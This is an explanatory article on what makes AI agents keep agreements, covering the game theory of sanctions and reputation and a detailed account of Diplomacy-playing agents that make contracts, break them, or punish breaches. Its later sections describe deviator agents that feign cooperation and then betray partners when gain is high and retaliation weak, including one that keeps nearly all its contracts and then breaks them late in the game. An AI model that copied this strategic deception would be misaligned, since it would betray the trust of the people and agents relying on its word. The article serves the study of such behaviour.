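# Enforcing agreements between AI agents: sanctions, contracts and reputation as reasons to negotiate honestly

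## When keeping an agreement pays: the basic ideas

An agreement is a statement, accepted by two or more agents, about what each of them will do later. AI agents now make agreements when they bargain over prices, divide up work or plan joint moves in a game. Usually nothing in the environment stops an agent from committing a breach, which means taking an action that the agreement ruled out. Enforcement attaches a penalty, or sanction, to the breach. A partner may retaliate, an institution may collect a fine, or a bad record may deter future partners.

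Economists and game theorists worked out the logic of enforcement for people and firms long before anyone trained a program to negotiate. Its central inequality, which can be worked by hand, compares what an agent gains from a breach today with what it loses later as a result. Whether honesty is an agent's most profitable policy (the rule by which it chooses its action in each situation) depends on the numbers in that inequality and on what we mean by honesty.

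### Three things called honesty

An agent is sincere if, when it makes a promise, it intends to keep it. It keeps its word if it later does what it promised. It can also be truthful about facts, such as the quality of its goods or the lowest price it would accept.

Being honest when making an agreement is different from keeping it. A supplier that sincerely promises delivery on Friday, then loses its only van and cannot deliver, still breaches the agreement. Another supplier never meant to deliver, but finds on Thursday that delivering costs less than failing to deliver, and so keeps a promise it made in bad faith. A third delivers on time after lying about where the goods came from.

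Enforcement directly affects only whether agents keep their word, because sanctions can only be applied to behavior that someone can observe. Neither a partner nor a program that collects fines can check an agent's intentions. A false statement about facts is a breach only if the agreement covers those facts, and even then someone has to be able to find out the truth. Enforcement may still improve sincerity indirectly, but only to the extent that it keeps agents from gaining by breaking promises, which gives them less reason to make promises they plan to break.

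The inequality does not cover whether an agent is morally obliged to keep an agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the puzzle that a person who promises seems to create an obligation just by speaking, which Hume found as mysterious as transubstantiation. An agent might have such an obligation even if nobody would ever punish a breach. The discussion below considers only whether a breach is profitable.

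### Talk that costs nothing

Game theorists call unenforced messages cheap talk. Sending one does not itself reduce the sender's payoff or restrict what the sender may do afterwards. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, add that nobody can verify them. Such messages can still be useful. If two people want to dine together and have three equally good restaurants to choose from, one sentence can settle the matter, and neither has a reason to lie.

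Farrell and Rabin use two tests to explain why this works. A statement of intent is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I'm off to the second restaurant" passes both tests.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of a situation where cheating tempts both sides. Each of two players either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each earns 3; if both defect, each earns 1; if only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. If the players agree to cooperate, each still earns more by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). The promise "I will cooperate" therefore fails both tests, because the speaker has no reason to keep it and wants the listener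 to believe it whether or not it is true. If they play only once, purely self-interested players should ignore the promise.

Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less, and to question each other less, than game theory suggests they should. But we cannot assume that an agent trained to maximise its own score will behave the same way.

A binding agreement removes the problem because the environment prevents the parties from breaking it. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, points out that traditional economic models implicitly assume an all-powerful legal system that perfectly enforces whatever the parties agree.

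Most real agreements lie somewhere between cheap talk and that ideal, and there are broadly three ways to make them worth keeping:

- The partner retaliates. It usually notices the breach because it suffers from it, and it punishes by withdrawing cooperation or attacking. It also bears the cost of doing so, and it needs to meet the offender again.
- An institution fines the offender. The two parties need never meet again, but somebody has to detect the breach, have the power to collect the money, and cover the expense of running the system.
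- Third parties learn of the breach and treat the offender worse. This is reputation: a record of past conduct that reaches future partners. An online seller that cheats one buyer may lose the custom of many others, provided the cheated buyer reports it and the others read the report.

Real arrangements often mix these mechanisms. Wolitzky describes a model by Hadfield and Weingast in which a seller deals with two buyers who cannot talk to each other. Only a boycott by both would cost the seller enough to deter cheating. An institution can solve this problem without collecting fines, by publicly ruling on whether the seller cheated. If its rulings are accurate enough, both buyers can act on the same ruling.

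### The keep-or-break condition

Suppose an agent makes a one-time gain of G by breaching an agreement. The detection probability, q, is the probability that somebody notices the breach and attributes it to the right agent. If this happens, the agent earns L less in every later round than it would have by keeping its word. After each round, play continues with probability d.

The loss in the next round matters only if there is a next round, which has probability d. The loss in the round after that has probability d², and so on. The expected number of later rounds is

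d + d² + d³ + … = d/(1 − d)

so keeping the agreement pays when

**G ≤ q × L × d/(1 − d)**

For an agent to have reason to keep the agreement, the gain from a breach must not exceed the chance of detection times the loss per round times the number of rounds the agent can still expect to play. Economists often interpret d as patience, the weight an agent puts on the next round relative to this one, and the algebra is the same. Wolitzky gives the version for perfect monitoring (q = 1).

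In the prisoner's dilemma above, a breach earns 5 instead of 3, so G = 2. If the partner responds by defecting forever, the offender earns 1 a round instead of 3, so L = 2. When detection is certain, the condition becomes 2 ≤ 2 × d/(1 − d), which holds when d is at least 1/2, meaning that the agent expects at least one more round on average. If half of all breaches go undetected, d must be at least 2/3, or two more expected rounds. At q = 1/10, d must be at least about 0.91, or ten more expected rounds.

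If an agent cannot do better by breaching an agreement once, it cannot do better by breaching repeatedly until it is caught. With q = 1/2 and d = 2/3, for example, an agent that breaches in every round until caught expects 9 in total, the same as one that always keeps its word.

The detection probability tends to fall as a group grows. If an inspector can check only 5 of 100 agents in each round, chosen at random, q is 1/20, and in this example honesty is in an agent's interest only if it expects at least twenty further rounds. Wolitzky makes the more general point that cooperation in a large population depends on how much information monitoring produces about each player, relative to how patient the players are. If monitoring is perfect, the required patience need not rise with the number of players.

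The condition also assumes that honest agents are never punished for a bad record they got by mistake, and that offenders cannot shed a bad record by changing their names. If either assumption fails, keeping one's word is worth less than the formula implies.

With a one-off fine F in place of the lasting loss, the condition is shorter:

**G ≤ q × F**

With G = 2, a fine of 2 is enough if detection is certain, 4 if it happens half the time, and 20 if it happens one time in ten. This version doesn't depend on d, so a fine can enforce a single deal between strangers. Raising F can make up for a low q, but only if the offender can pay. Where the law caps the fine, other losses may have to add to the penalty. In a model by Jackson and Xing that Wolitzky surveys, an agent that shirks a task in the market pays a capped fine, and with some probability its home community also finds out and excludes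 it. Its expected penalty is the fine plus that probability times the loss from exclusion.

A fine large enough to make agents keep their promises may still be too small to make false promises unprofitable. Suppose a partner will cooperate only after an agreement, and every breach is fined 3. Promising and keeping the promise earns 3, promising and breaking it earns 5 − 3 = 2, and making no promise leads to mutual defection, which earns 1. Keeping the promise is best, but an agent that will not or cannot cooperate still does better by promising falsely than by declining, as long as the fine is below 4. Farrell and Rabin make the same point about cartels. A firm that plans to cheat on a deal to restrict output still wants its rival to accept the deal, unless the punishment would leave the cheating firm worse off than if the two had never begun to cooperate.

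### Known endings and empty threats

In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, retaliation cannot support cooperation between fully self-interested players. When both players know that a round is the last, a breach cannot lead to later losses, so d is zero, the right-hand side of the lasting-loss condition is zero, and any gain makes a breach profitable. In the round before, both players expect a breach in the last round whatever they do now, so a breach loses them nothing further and L is zero. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fines avoid this problem as long as the institution still exists to collect them after the last round.

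People follow this reasoning only in part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Howard Raiffa found in informal experiments around 1950 that subjects did not play as backward reasoning predicts, whether or not they had been tutored. Later experiments compare games with a fixed end to games that stop at random. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, found significantly less opportunism when the end was random. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) survey the laboratory evidence in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* and also describe studies that found no such difference. They give little weight to one of these studies because its subjects played only one repeated game and so could not learn from experience. In another, people contributed no more to a public good when the end was random, but their contributions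 fell more sharply between the first and last rounds when the end was fixed.

The loss L also has to be credible, because it deters a potential offender only if the offender expects somebody to impose it. Sorin (2023) credits Reinhard Selten with the requirement that a punishment is credible only if carrying it out is an equilibrium after any history of play. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its strategy alone. Permanent mutual defection meets this requirement, since defecting against a partner that defects earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. A threat to ruin oneself in order to hurt the offender fails it, because the punisher would do better by not carrying out the threat.

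Carrying out a threat can hurt the punisher even if the threat passes Selten's test. A punisher that defects for ever also drops from 3 to 1 in every round, and both players would gain from returning to cooperation. If the offender expects forgiveness, it expects to lose less. In the example, a single round of mutual defection followed by full forgiveness never deters a breach, because the offender gains 2 now and loses at most 2 × d, which is less than 2.

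### Who pays for the punishment

When punishing cheats benefits a whole group, each member would prefer to share the benefit and leave the punishing to others. This is called second-order free riding. Suppose a trader loses 1 by punishing a cheat, and the punishment deters later cheating, which is worth 0.5 to each of ten traders. The group gains 5 and loses only 1, but the trader who does the punishing ends up 0.5 worse off. Marketplace ratings create the same problem. A cheated buyer who writes a bad review spends time on something that mostly benefits strangers, and the seller may retaliate. Wolitzky cites evidence that eBay sellers in 2006 and 2007 answered negative ratings with negative ratings of the buyers. In 2008, eBay switched to a system that rates only sellers.

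A specialist enforcer needs a reason to punish breaches, just as the other parties do. Wolitzky discusses a model, which he wrote with Acemoglu, in which one enforcer benefits when everyone else cooperates and can hurt offenders, but only by making itself worse off too. If any breach ends cooperation for good, the enforcer gains nothing by punishing and so will not do it. It has a reason to punish if cooperation resumes once it has punished the offender and the offender has made amends.

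### What the folk theorem promises

The general result is the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. If players are patient enough and observe each other well enough, credible punishments can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it as an equilibrium of the repeated game. These outcomes include both players keeping their agreement in every round, but also many worse ones, and permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium however patient the players are.

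The theorem shows that honest dealing can sustain itself once established, but not that players will establish it, let alone that agents learning by trial and error will.

Experiments with people support this. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. In the first round of their seventh repeated game, about 49% of subjects cooperated where cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14% where it could not. Their earlier experiment, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found that cooperation fell to low levels with experience wherever it could not be an equilibrium. Cooperation among experienced players thus seems to last only if the keep-or-break condition holds, but about half of them defected even when it did.

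Part of the explanation is that the condition ignores what an agent loses if it keeps its word and the other does not. The condition assumes that the partner starts out cooperating. Suppose instead that the agent thinks its partner is equally likely to start out cooperating or to defect from the start. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating until the partner defects is then the better choice only if d is at least 0.6, rather than 0.5. The gap between the two thresholds widens when a lone cooperator has more to lose. This stricter test predicts behaviour somewhat better (56% against 16% in the seventh game), though some treatments that pass it still show little cooperation. All these subjects were people, with a lifetime of making and keeping promises. A newly trained agent has no such history and may never cooperate for long enough to discover that doing so raises its payoff.

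## Diplomacy agents that make agreements and break them

Players of the board game Diplomacy have good reasons to make agreements and frequent chances to profit by breaking them. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) gave programs that already played the game well a way to agree on their next moves. They then set programs that always kept their agreements against programs that broke them whenever that looked profitable. No program punished a breach in these first experiments, so the results show how much agreements are worth when everyone keeps them and how much a program gains by breaking them without consequences, which is the baseline for the rest of the discussion.

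### How the game works

Seven players each command a European power in the years before the First World War. The map is divided into provinces, 34 of which are supply centers, and a player who controls 18 supply centers wins. Each turn, every player writes an order for each of their armies and fleets. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighboring province, or support another unit. All orders take effect at the same time.

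Support decides most conflicts, because single units are equally strong. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) gives an example in which a Red unit in Burgundy and a Blue unit in Gascony both try to enter Paris, and neither gets in. If another Red unit, in Picardy, supports the one in Burgundy, Red takes Paris. A unit may also support another player's unit, so two players who coordinate can take provinces that neither could take alone.

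Players negotiate before they write their orders. They can promise to support another player or to stay out of a province, but these promises are not binding. A player who has promised support can order an attack instead, and the partner finds out only when all the orders take effect.

Programs struggle with Diplomacy partly because players have so many options each turn. A player has between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal combinations of orders on a turn, whereas a chess player has fewer than 100 legal moves. Researchers have often worked on a simpler version without negotiation, called No-Press Diplomacy.

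### Earlier programs, with and without betrayal

Some earlier test environments ruled out cheating. One of them, a software framework called BANDANA, hosted a league of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition in 2017. Entrants wrote only the part of the agent that negotiates. Every agent used the same ready-made module to choose its moves, and that module always obeyed the deals. In *Agent Madoff*, Tan (2019) describes one entrant, which could commit a unit to a specific order in a specific season or agree with other powers to keep out of certain provinces. Tan notes that no agent could gain by cheating another. Such a competition can test how well agents find good deals, but not whether they would keep them.

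*DipBlue*, by Ferreira, Lopes Cardoso and Reis, describes a 2015 agent that played in an environment where agents could break agreements. The agent keeps a trust score for each opponent, starting at 1. Attacks and betrayals lower the score, while kept agreements and a neighbor's restraint raise it. An attack by a trusted player lowers the score more than an attack by a known enemy. DipBlue uses the score to decide which requests to accept, whom to attack, and whether to carry out a deal it has already made, so it can also betray its allies.

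Ferreira and colleagues ran 70 games in each of several line-ups. DipBlue finished best on average when its negotiating partner was Naive, a simpler agent that could not detect betrayal. Naive finished worse in those games than a version of the program that did not negotiate. When two DipBlues played together, each could detect the other's betrayals, and both did worse than DipBlue did alongside Naive.

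That fits the idea that detection makes betrayal less profitable, though the evidence is weak. There were few games, and the programs played so predictably that results depended heavily on which country each one was assigned. Trust scores did not always help. DipBlue's average finishing position (1 is best) against six opponents that never negotiated was 4.63, compared with 4.3 for the version without negotiation or trust scores. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that it became too aggressive towards neighbors that attacked it.

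### Contracts for the next turn

To study breaches precisely, one needs to know exactly what each agent has agreed to. Kramár and colleagues define a contract as a pair of restrictions on what two agents may do on the next turn. An action here means a complete set of orders for all of an agent's units. If agents *i* and *j* can legally choose from the sets of actions Aᵢ and Aⱼ, a contract between them is

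**D = (Rᵢ, Rⱼ)**

where Rᵢ is the part of Aᵢ that agent *i* may still choose, and Rⱼ is the part of Aⱼ that agent *j* may still choose. Agent *i* commits a breach if it takes an action outside Rᵢ.

In one of their examples, Red agrees to move its unit from Piedmont to Marseilles and not to move its unit from Ruhr to Burgundy. In return, Green agrees to move its unit from Brest to Gascony. The set R for Red contains every combination of Red orders that meets both of Red's conditions, so Red may order its other units as it likes.

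A breach of a contract like this is detected with probability 1, because every player sees the orders once they take effect and the contract specifies which orders it allows. Most agreements outside games are vaguer, and their breaches are harder to observe.

### Two ways to reach an agreement

Kramár and colleagues tested two protocols, or sets of rules for negotiating. Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, each pair of agents has only one possible contract, and each agent decides whether to propose it. The contract takes effect if both propose it; otherwise, both remain free to take any action.

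The contract was a peace treaty. An agent violates it by trying to move a unit into a province that the partner occupies, by entering or holding a supply center that the partner owns, or by helping another unit do either. An agent can make peace with several others on the same turn, and its action must then satisfy all of its treaties.

The Propose-Choose protocol allows much more specific agreements, and takes two steps:

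1. Each agent may propose one contract to each of the other six. The contract names the exact order for every unit on both sides, so Rᵢ and Rⱼ each contain a single action.
2. Each agent chooses one contract from all those it has sent or received. Two agents have an agreement only if they choose the same one.

Two agents could easily fail to reach an agreement if each chose its own proposal. Kramár and colleagues therefore let an agent indicate that it would accept either its own proposal to a partner or the partner's proposal to it. If both agents do this but prefer different proposals, the protocol picks one of the two at random.

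Each agent can end up with only one contract per turn, so proposers compete for partners. An agent that proposes a contract mostly for its own benefit will probably lose the partner to another agent with a better offer.

### How the agents decide what to agree to

The agents rely on two neural networks. A policy network gives the probability that a player will take each action in a given position, and a value network estimates each player's chance of winning from there. Earlier researchers had trained both for No-Press Diplomacy, first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by the results of play. Kramár and colleagues kept these networks fixed and built the negotiation on top of them.

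A silent agent chooses its move through a procedure called Sampled Best Response. It draws a number of candidate actions from its own policy, and a number of guesses about what the other six players will do from theirs. It then works out the position that would follow from each combination, which is possible because Diplomacy has no dice or hidden cards. If it has made M guesses, its estimate for a candidate action c is

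**Q(c) = (1/M) × [V(c, guess 1) + … + V(c, guess M)]**

where V is the value network's estimate of the agent's chance of winning from the resulting position. The agent plays the candidate with the highest Q.

An agent can use the same kind of simulation to value a contract. It sets the probability of every action the contract forbids to zero and scales up the rest so that they again add up to 1. It proposes a peace treaty if its average chance of winning is higher when it simulates the next turn with the treaty than without it. The other side runs the same check before making its own proposal, so the agent doesn't need to check whether the other side would gain.

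Propose-Choose requires a larger search because any pair of actions, one from each side, is a possible contract. The agent samples actions for both sides and keeps the most promising ones, giving some weight to the partner's chance of winning as well as its own. It then pairs these actions into candidate contracts and chooses among them.

For this it uses the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule in game theory for picking a fair and efficient deal. Let d₁ and d₂ be the two agents' chances of winning under a contract, and d₁⁰ and d₂⁰ their chances if they make no deal with each other. The rule picks the contract that maximizes the product of the gains:

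**(d₁ − d₁⁰) × (d₂ − d₂⁰)**

A contract that leaves either agent worse off than no deal counts as zero. Suppose that without a deal Red has a 10% chance of winning and Green has 20%, and that they can choose from four contracts:

| Contract | Red's chance | Green's chance | Gains in percentage points | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18% | 22% | 8 and 2 | 16 |
| B | 15% | 25% | 5 and 5 | 25 |
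| C | 12% | 30% | 2 and 10 | 20 |
| D | 24% | 19% | 14 and −1 | 0 |

The rule picks B, even though C and D would each add more to the two agents' combined chances. Both sides are also likely to accept a balanced deal.

The result depends on what each side could get elsewhere. If Green could reach 24% through a deal with Blue, that becomes its no-deal value. Contract A now scores zero, B scores 5 × 1 = 5, and C scores 2 × 6 = 12, so Green's outside option moves the choice to C, the contract that favors Green.

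Each agent estimates these outside options by simulating the bargaining among all seven players. It works out which contract each pair would pick given the current no-deal values. It then moves each player's no-deal value towards what that player could get from its best alternative partner, and repeats both steps.

Later work also uses trained networks to value agreements. *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions* (2025) describes a method that samples likely orders with models from Cicero, a Diplomacy agent that negotiates in ordinary language. The method values an agreement using an approximate equilibrium in which both parties honor the agreement. Kramár and colleagues' negotiators also assume that both sides will comply when they value a contract, so a contract they rate highly may be a bad one to sign with an agent that will break it.

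### What agreements are worth when everyone keeps them

Kramár and colleagues call their agents that keep their agreements Baseline Negotiators. They first tested these agents against silent agents that used the same networks and procedure for choosing moves, so the main difference was the ability to make agreements. They varied the number of negotiators from one to six, filled the remaining seats with silent agents, and ran 10,000 games in each setting.

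Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. Their advantage grew with the number of other negotiators they could partner with. Kramár and colleagues tried only peace treaties under Mutual Proposal and note that another type of contract might do better, so the gap between the protocols doesn't show that detailed plans always beat simple treaties.

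These ratios also reflect how badly the silent agents did. If the figure of 2.49 comes from games with six negotiators and one silent agent, as the trend suggests, and each game has one winner, then each negotiator wins about 15.6% of games and the silent agent about 6.3%. Seven equal players would each win 14.3%, so each negotiator gains a little, while the silent agent, left out of their agreements, loses more than half of its wins.

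### Two kinds of deviator

The agreements in those games were binding only because a Baseline Negotiator never considers an action that its contract forbids. The game would still accept the forbidden orders. Kramár and colleagues next introduced deviators, which may break the contract when they move but negotiate exactly as Baseline Negotiators do, so other agents cannot tell the two apart during negotiation.

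The Simple Deviator acts as if it had never agreed to a contract. It chooses among all its legal actions using the silent agent's procedure, and it doesn't use the contract to predict what its partner will do. It breaks the contract only when the move it would have chosen anyway happens to violate it.

The Conditional Deviator uses the contract as information about its partner. When it has an agreement, it goes through four steps:

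1. It simulates the next turn on the assumption that its partner will comply.
2. It finds the best action it can among samples from its unrestricted policy, which may include breaches.
3. It finds the best action it can among samples that respect all its contracts.
4. It commits the breach if the unrestricted action has the higher estimated value, and otherwise keeps its word.

The Conditional Deviator breaks an agreement whenever it estimates that it would gain even slightly by doing so.

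Kramár and colleagues played one to six deviators against Baseline Negotiators, again for 10,000 games per setting. The Simple Deviator won significantly more often than the Baseline Negotiators, which kept their agreements, and the Conditional Deviator won two to three times as often as they did. If a single deviator wins three times as often as each of six compliant opponents, it wins a third of all games and each opponent wins a ninth.

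### Why keeping one's word is exploitable

Even the Simple Deviator benefits from its partner's promises, because it gets the partner's restraint or help without having to give any in return. In a peace treaty, for example, the partner gives up attacking the deviator, while the deviator remains free to attack.

The Conditional Deviator gains more because it also knows something about the partner's next move. Diplomacy players submit their orders simultaneously, so they normally have to guess what the others will do. A Propose-Choose contract specifies an order for each of the partner's units, so an agent that can count on the partner to comply can choose its own orders as if it were moving second.

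A contract can create a reason to attack that did not exist before. Suppose Red could attack one of Green's supply centers. Attacking gives Red a 19% chance of winning if Green leaves the center open and an 11% chance if Green guards it, while a quiet move gives Red 16% either way. If Green is equally likely to guard the center or leave it open, attacking gives Red a 15% chance on average, so the quiet move is better. Now suppose Red and Green sign a contract that sends Green's unit elsewhere and commits Red to the quiet move. Red can now expect the center to be open, which raises the expected chance of winning by attacking to 19%, so a Conditional Deviator playing Red will break the contract.

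Green cannot anticipate the attack and defend against it, because a Baseline Negotiator also assumes that its partner will comply. A peace treaty still leaves Green many moves to choose from, and it picks one that works well against a peaceful neighbor. That move may leave it exposed if the neighbor attacks.

The Conditional Deviator's advantage depends on having compliant partners. If two Conditional Deviators sign a contract with each other, each plans as if the other will comply, and each may be wrong. The experiments therefore show that breaking agreements gives an agent a large advantage over agents that always comply and keep signing contracts after a betrayal, but not that it is the best policy against every kind of opponent.

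The keep-or-break condition explains why. Detection is certain in these games, but a Baseline Negotiator treats a known deviator like everyone else, so being caught doesn't hurt the deviator in later agreements and any gain makes a breach worthwhile. The value network looks beyond the next turn, but it comes from a version of the game without negotiation, so there is no obvious way for its estimates to include the harm of losing a partner's trust. Kramár and colleagues had to build agents that retaliate so that deviators would be worse off later for breaking an agreement.

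## Diplomacy agents that punish broken agreements

In the second half of their study, Kramár and colleagues gave compliant agents a way to respond to betrayal. They built two kinds of Defensive Agent, which negotiate and move exactly like Baseline Negotiators until a partner breaks an agreement with them. After each turn, a Defensive Agent compares its partner's orders with the contract. If the partner has broken it, the agent treats that partner differently for the rest of the game. It responds only to breaches of its own agreements, so if Red betrays Green, Blue goes on dealing with Red as before. The victim therefore has to detect and punish the breach itself, and it takes any losses that result from punishing.

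### Refusing to deal and fighting back

The Binary Negotiator stops making agreements with a player that breaks one. Under Mutual Proposal, it never again proposes a peace treaty to that player, and under Propose-Choose, it never again chooses a contract with that player. The offender loses a partner whose promises it could exploit, but the Binary Negotiator doesn't go out of its way to attack it and still picks the move that gives itself the best chance of winning. The Binary Negotiator loses little by refusing further agreements if the offender would have broken those too.

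The Sanctioning Agent changes its goal. Bachrach and Kramár call it "an opponent with a grudge". Agent *i* normally ranks its possible moves by Vᵢ, its own estimated chance of winning from the position that would follow. Once agent *j* has broken a contract with it, agent *i* ranks them by

**Vᵢ − α × Vⱼ**

where α sets how much weight it puts on harming the offender. With α = 0, it behaves like a Baseline Negotiator. With α = 1, the value used in the experiments, taking one percentage point off the offender's chance of winning is worth as much as adding one point to its own. If α is very large, it tries only to make the offender lose.

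If several players have betrayed a Sanctioning Agent, it subtracts each one's chance of winning from its own score. It also uses this altered score to decide which contracts to accept from other players, so it favors deals that hurt the players who betrayed it. It always keeps its own contracts.

### What a punishment costs

Suppose Red has broken a contract with Green, a Sanctioning Agent. Green can now either build up its own position or attack Red:

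| Green's move | Green's chance of winning | Red's chance | Other five players together | Green's score (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build up | 20% | 25% | 55% | 20 − 25 = −5 |
| Attack Red | 17% | 15% | 68% | 17 − 15 = 2 |

A Baseline Negotiator would build up, because 20% is more than 17%. The Sanctioning Agent attacks, giving up 3 percentage points of its own to take 10 from Red. It would do so at any α above 0.3. With α = 1, it accepts any sacrifice smaller than the harm it does, so if the attack only brought Red down to 23%, Green would build up instead. Sometimes the move that hurts the offender most is also Green's best move, so punishing requires no sacrifice and a Baseline Negotiator would do the same.

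In the example, Green and Red lose 13 points between them, and these go to the other five players, who have done nothing to earn them. We can see how general this is by rewriting the score. Let O be the combined chance of winning of all the players that have not betrayed Green. Since all the chances add up to 1, the offenders' combined chance is 1 − V − O, where V is Green's own chance. With α = 1, Green's score is then

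**V − (1 − V − O) = 2V + O − 1**

A Sanctioning Agent behaves as if a win by any player that has not betrayed it were worth half as much as its own win. Bystanders benefit from the punishment without giving anything up, which makes second-order free riding attractive.

Under this formula, punishment no longer affects Green's choice of moves if all six other players have betrayed it. O is then zero, so Green's score ranks moves in the same order as V alone. Green can hurt the offenders as a group only by winning, which it was already trying to do.

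### How many punishers it takes

For each kind of Defensive Agent, Kramár and colleagues ran seven-player games in which one to six players were Conditional Deviators and the rest were Defensive Agents of that kind. Conditional Deviators had won two to three times as often as Baseline Negotiators.

Binary Negotiators greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and in some line-ups won more often than the deviators. But the deviators could still win more often when only a few of the players were Binary Negotiators. Sanctioning Agents did better. Under both protocols, a deviator won much less often than a Sanctioning Agent whenever Sanctioning Agents outnumbered deviators (at least four against at most three).

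Kramár and colleagues explain that with enough retaliators in the game, an agent that always deviates loses more later than it gains immediately. How punishment works in a seven-player game also helps explain why a majority matters. With five deviators and two Sanctioning Agents, each deviator faces at most two punishers, who may have to fight all five deviators. If a punisher weakens one deviator, most of the other players who could benefit are also deviators. With one deviator and six Sanctioning Agents, all six may punish the deviator, and every point it loses goes to them, so they gain as a group even if the agent doing the punishing loses.

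Defensive Agents deal with honest partners just as Baseline Negotiators do, so the threat of punishment does not reduce the benefits of cooperation when everyone keeps their agreements.

The Conditional Deviator is easy to defeat, though, because it doesn't respond to deterrence. The Sanctioning Agents add a loss L to the keep-or-break condition, but the Conditional Deviator ignores it and so makes enemies early in the game. To find out whether sanctions make honesty profitable, we need a deviator that takes the punishment into account.

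### A deviator that waits

Kramár and colleagues built such an agent, the Learned Deviator. A Defensive Agent never makes another agreement with a player that has betrayed it, so a deviator can betray each partner only once per game and has to choose when.

The Learned Deviator looks at two numbers on each turn. The immediate gain, φ, is its estimated chance of winning if it plays the best move it can find, minus its chance if it plays the best move that respects its contracts. The other number, ψ, measures how much its opponents' retaliation could add to its troubles:

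**ψ = the smaller of Vₚ and 1 − Vₛ − Vₚ**

Here Vₛ is the deviator's own chance of winning after the breach, and Vₚ is that of the strongest player with whom it has a contract. The expression 1 − Vₛ − Vₚ is the combined chance of everyone else. Three invented positions show why the formula takes the smaller of the two:

| Position after Red's breach | Red | Green, its strongest partner | Everyone else | ψ |
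|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open game | 30% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weak partner | 55% | 10% | 35% | 10% |
| Two-player race | 55% | 40% | 5% | 5% |

In the open game, Red has much to lose by provoking Green, which is strong enough to hurt Red and would otherwise have had other rivals to worry about. A weak Green can do little harm. In the two-player race, Green is strong, but Red has little to lose by angering it, because one of them will almost certainly win and Green already has every reason to stop Red. The rewritten score above leads to the same conclusion, since a Sanctioning Agent plays almost the same way after a betrayal as before it when O is close to zero.

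The Learned Deviator keeps all its contracts until the first turn on which φ is above one threshold and ψ is below another. From then on, it behaves like a Conditional Deviator. Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds by testing a grid of combinations. For each combination, they ran over 40,000 games in which one Learned Deviator played six Sanctioning Agents. The agent's learning consists only of this search, and its thresholds stay fixed during a game.

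With the best thresholds they found, the Learned Deviator behaved as follows:

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Share of contracts honored | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach, in turns | 101 | 110 |
| Share of games with a breach that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| How much more often it won than a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

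### Honesty per contract and honesty per game

The Learned Deviator aims only to win and can break any contract, but against opponents that punish broken agreements, it does best by keeping nearly all its contracts. Kramár and colleagues conclude that communication in these games is almost entirely truthful.

Honesty still wasn't the best policy. Under its most successful settings, the Learned Deviator kept its word for about four-fifths of the game and then betrayed its partners, which gained it an advantage of 1.7% or 1.0%. If its threshold for immediate gain had been high enough, it would never have broken an agreement. It would then have played exactly like the six Sanctioning Agents around it and won as often as they did.

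The advantage is very small. An agent that wins 1.7% more often than each of its six opponents wins about 14.5% of games, compared with an equal share of 14.3%. That is roughly one extra game in 480. Under Propose-Choose, the gain is about one extra game in 820.

The measured advantage may even be too small to distinguish from luck. With 40,000 independent games, its standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, almost as large as the advantage itself. Choosing the best of many threshold settings also tends to favor lucky results. Unless each figure is based on far more than 40,000 games, the results show that the best deviator of this type does about as well as an honest agent, but don't firmly establish that it does better.

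A more capable deviator might gain a larger advantage over the Sanctioning Agents than the Learned Deviator did in the experiment. The Learned Deviator considers only two features and follows a simple rule, and its breaches depend on an existing move-choosing procedure. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) developed that procedure and trained the networks behind it in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, and they found that their agents remained fairly exploitable. A deviator designed to find and use such weaknesses could do better.

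The share of contracts honored can also overstate how reliable the agent is over a whole game, because a long game can contain dozens of contracts. An agent that made 60 contracts per game and broke 0.3% of them would break an average of 0.18 per game. If it broke three contracts in each game in which it betrayed anyone, it would betray someone in 6% of games. If it broke only one, that would rise to 18%.

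In their main account, Kramár and colleagues say only that the Learned Deviator breaks agreements in few games, but their other figures imply a limit of about 27% of games. The agent wins about 14.5% of all games and 53.1% of those with a breach, so if breaches occurred in more games than that, its wins in those games alone would exceed its total. The true share may be far lower.

We also can't credit the betrayal with all the wins that followed it. The Learned Deviator waits until the immediate gain is large and the threat of retaliation is weak, so it is probably often in a strong position already. If it breaches in 5% of games, an overall gain of about 0.2 percentage points in its win rate amounts to about 4 points across those games. The agent would have won about 49% of them without betraying anyone.

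For the partner, when an agent breaks contracts matters more than how often. The agent keeps 99.8% of its contracts, but it breaks the others when doing so is most useful to it and the victim can do least about it. A partner can therefore learn little from a good record over the first 80 turns about what the agent will do when those conditions arise.

The Learned Deviator negotiates the same way whether or not it will keep the resulting contract, and decides only afterwards which move to make, so the contracts it keeps are not evidence of sincerity.

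### Why betrayal comes late

The Learned Deviator breaks agreements late in the game because the conditions it looks for tend to arise then. It has no rule to wait for a particular turn. As a Diplomacy game approaches its end, the possible gain from a breach rises because some players are close to winning. The expected loss falls because other players have few units left to retaliate with and fewer turns in which to do it.

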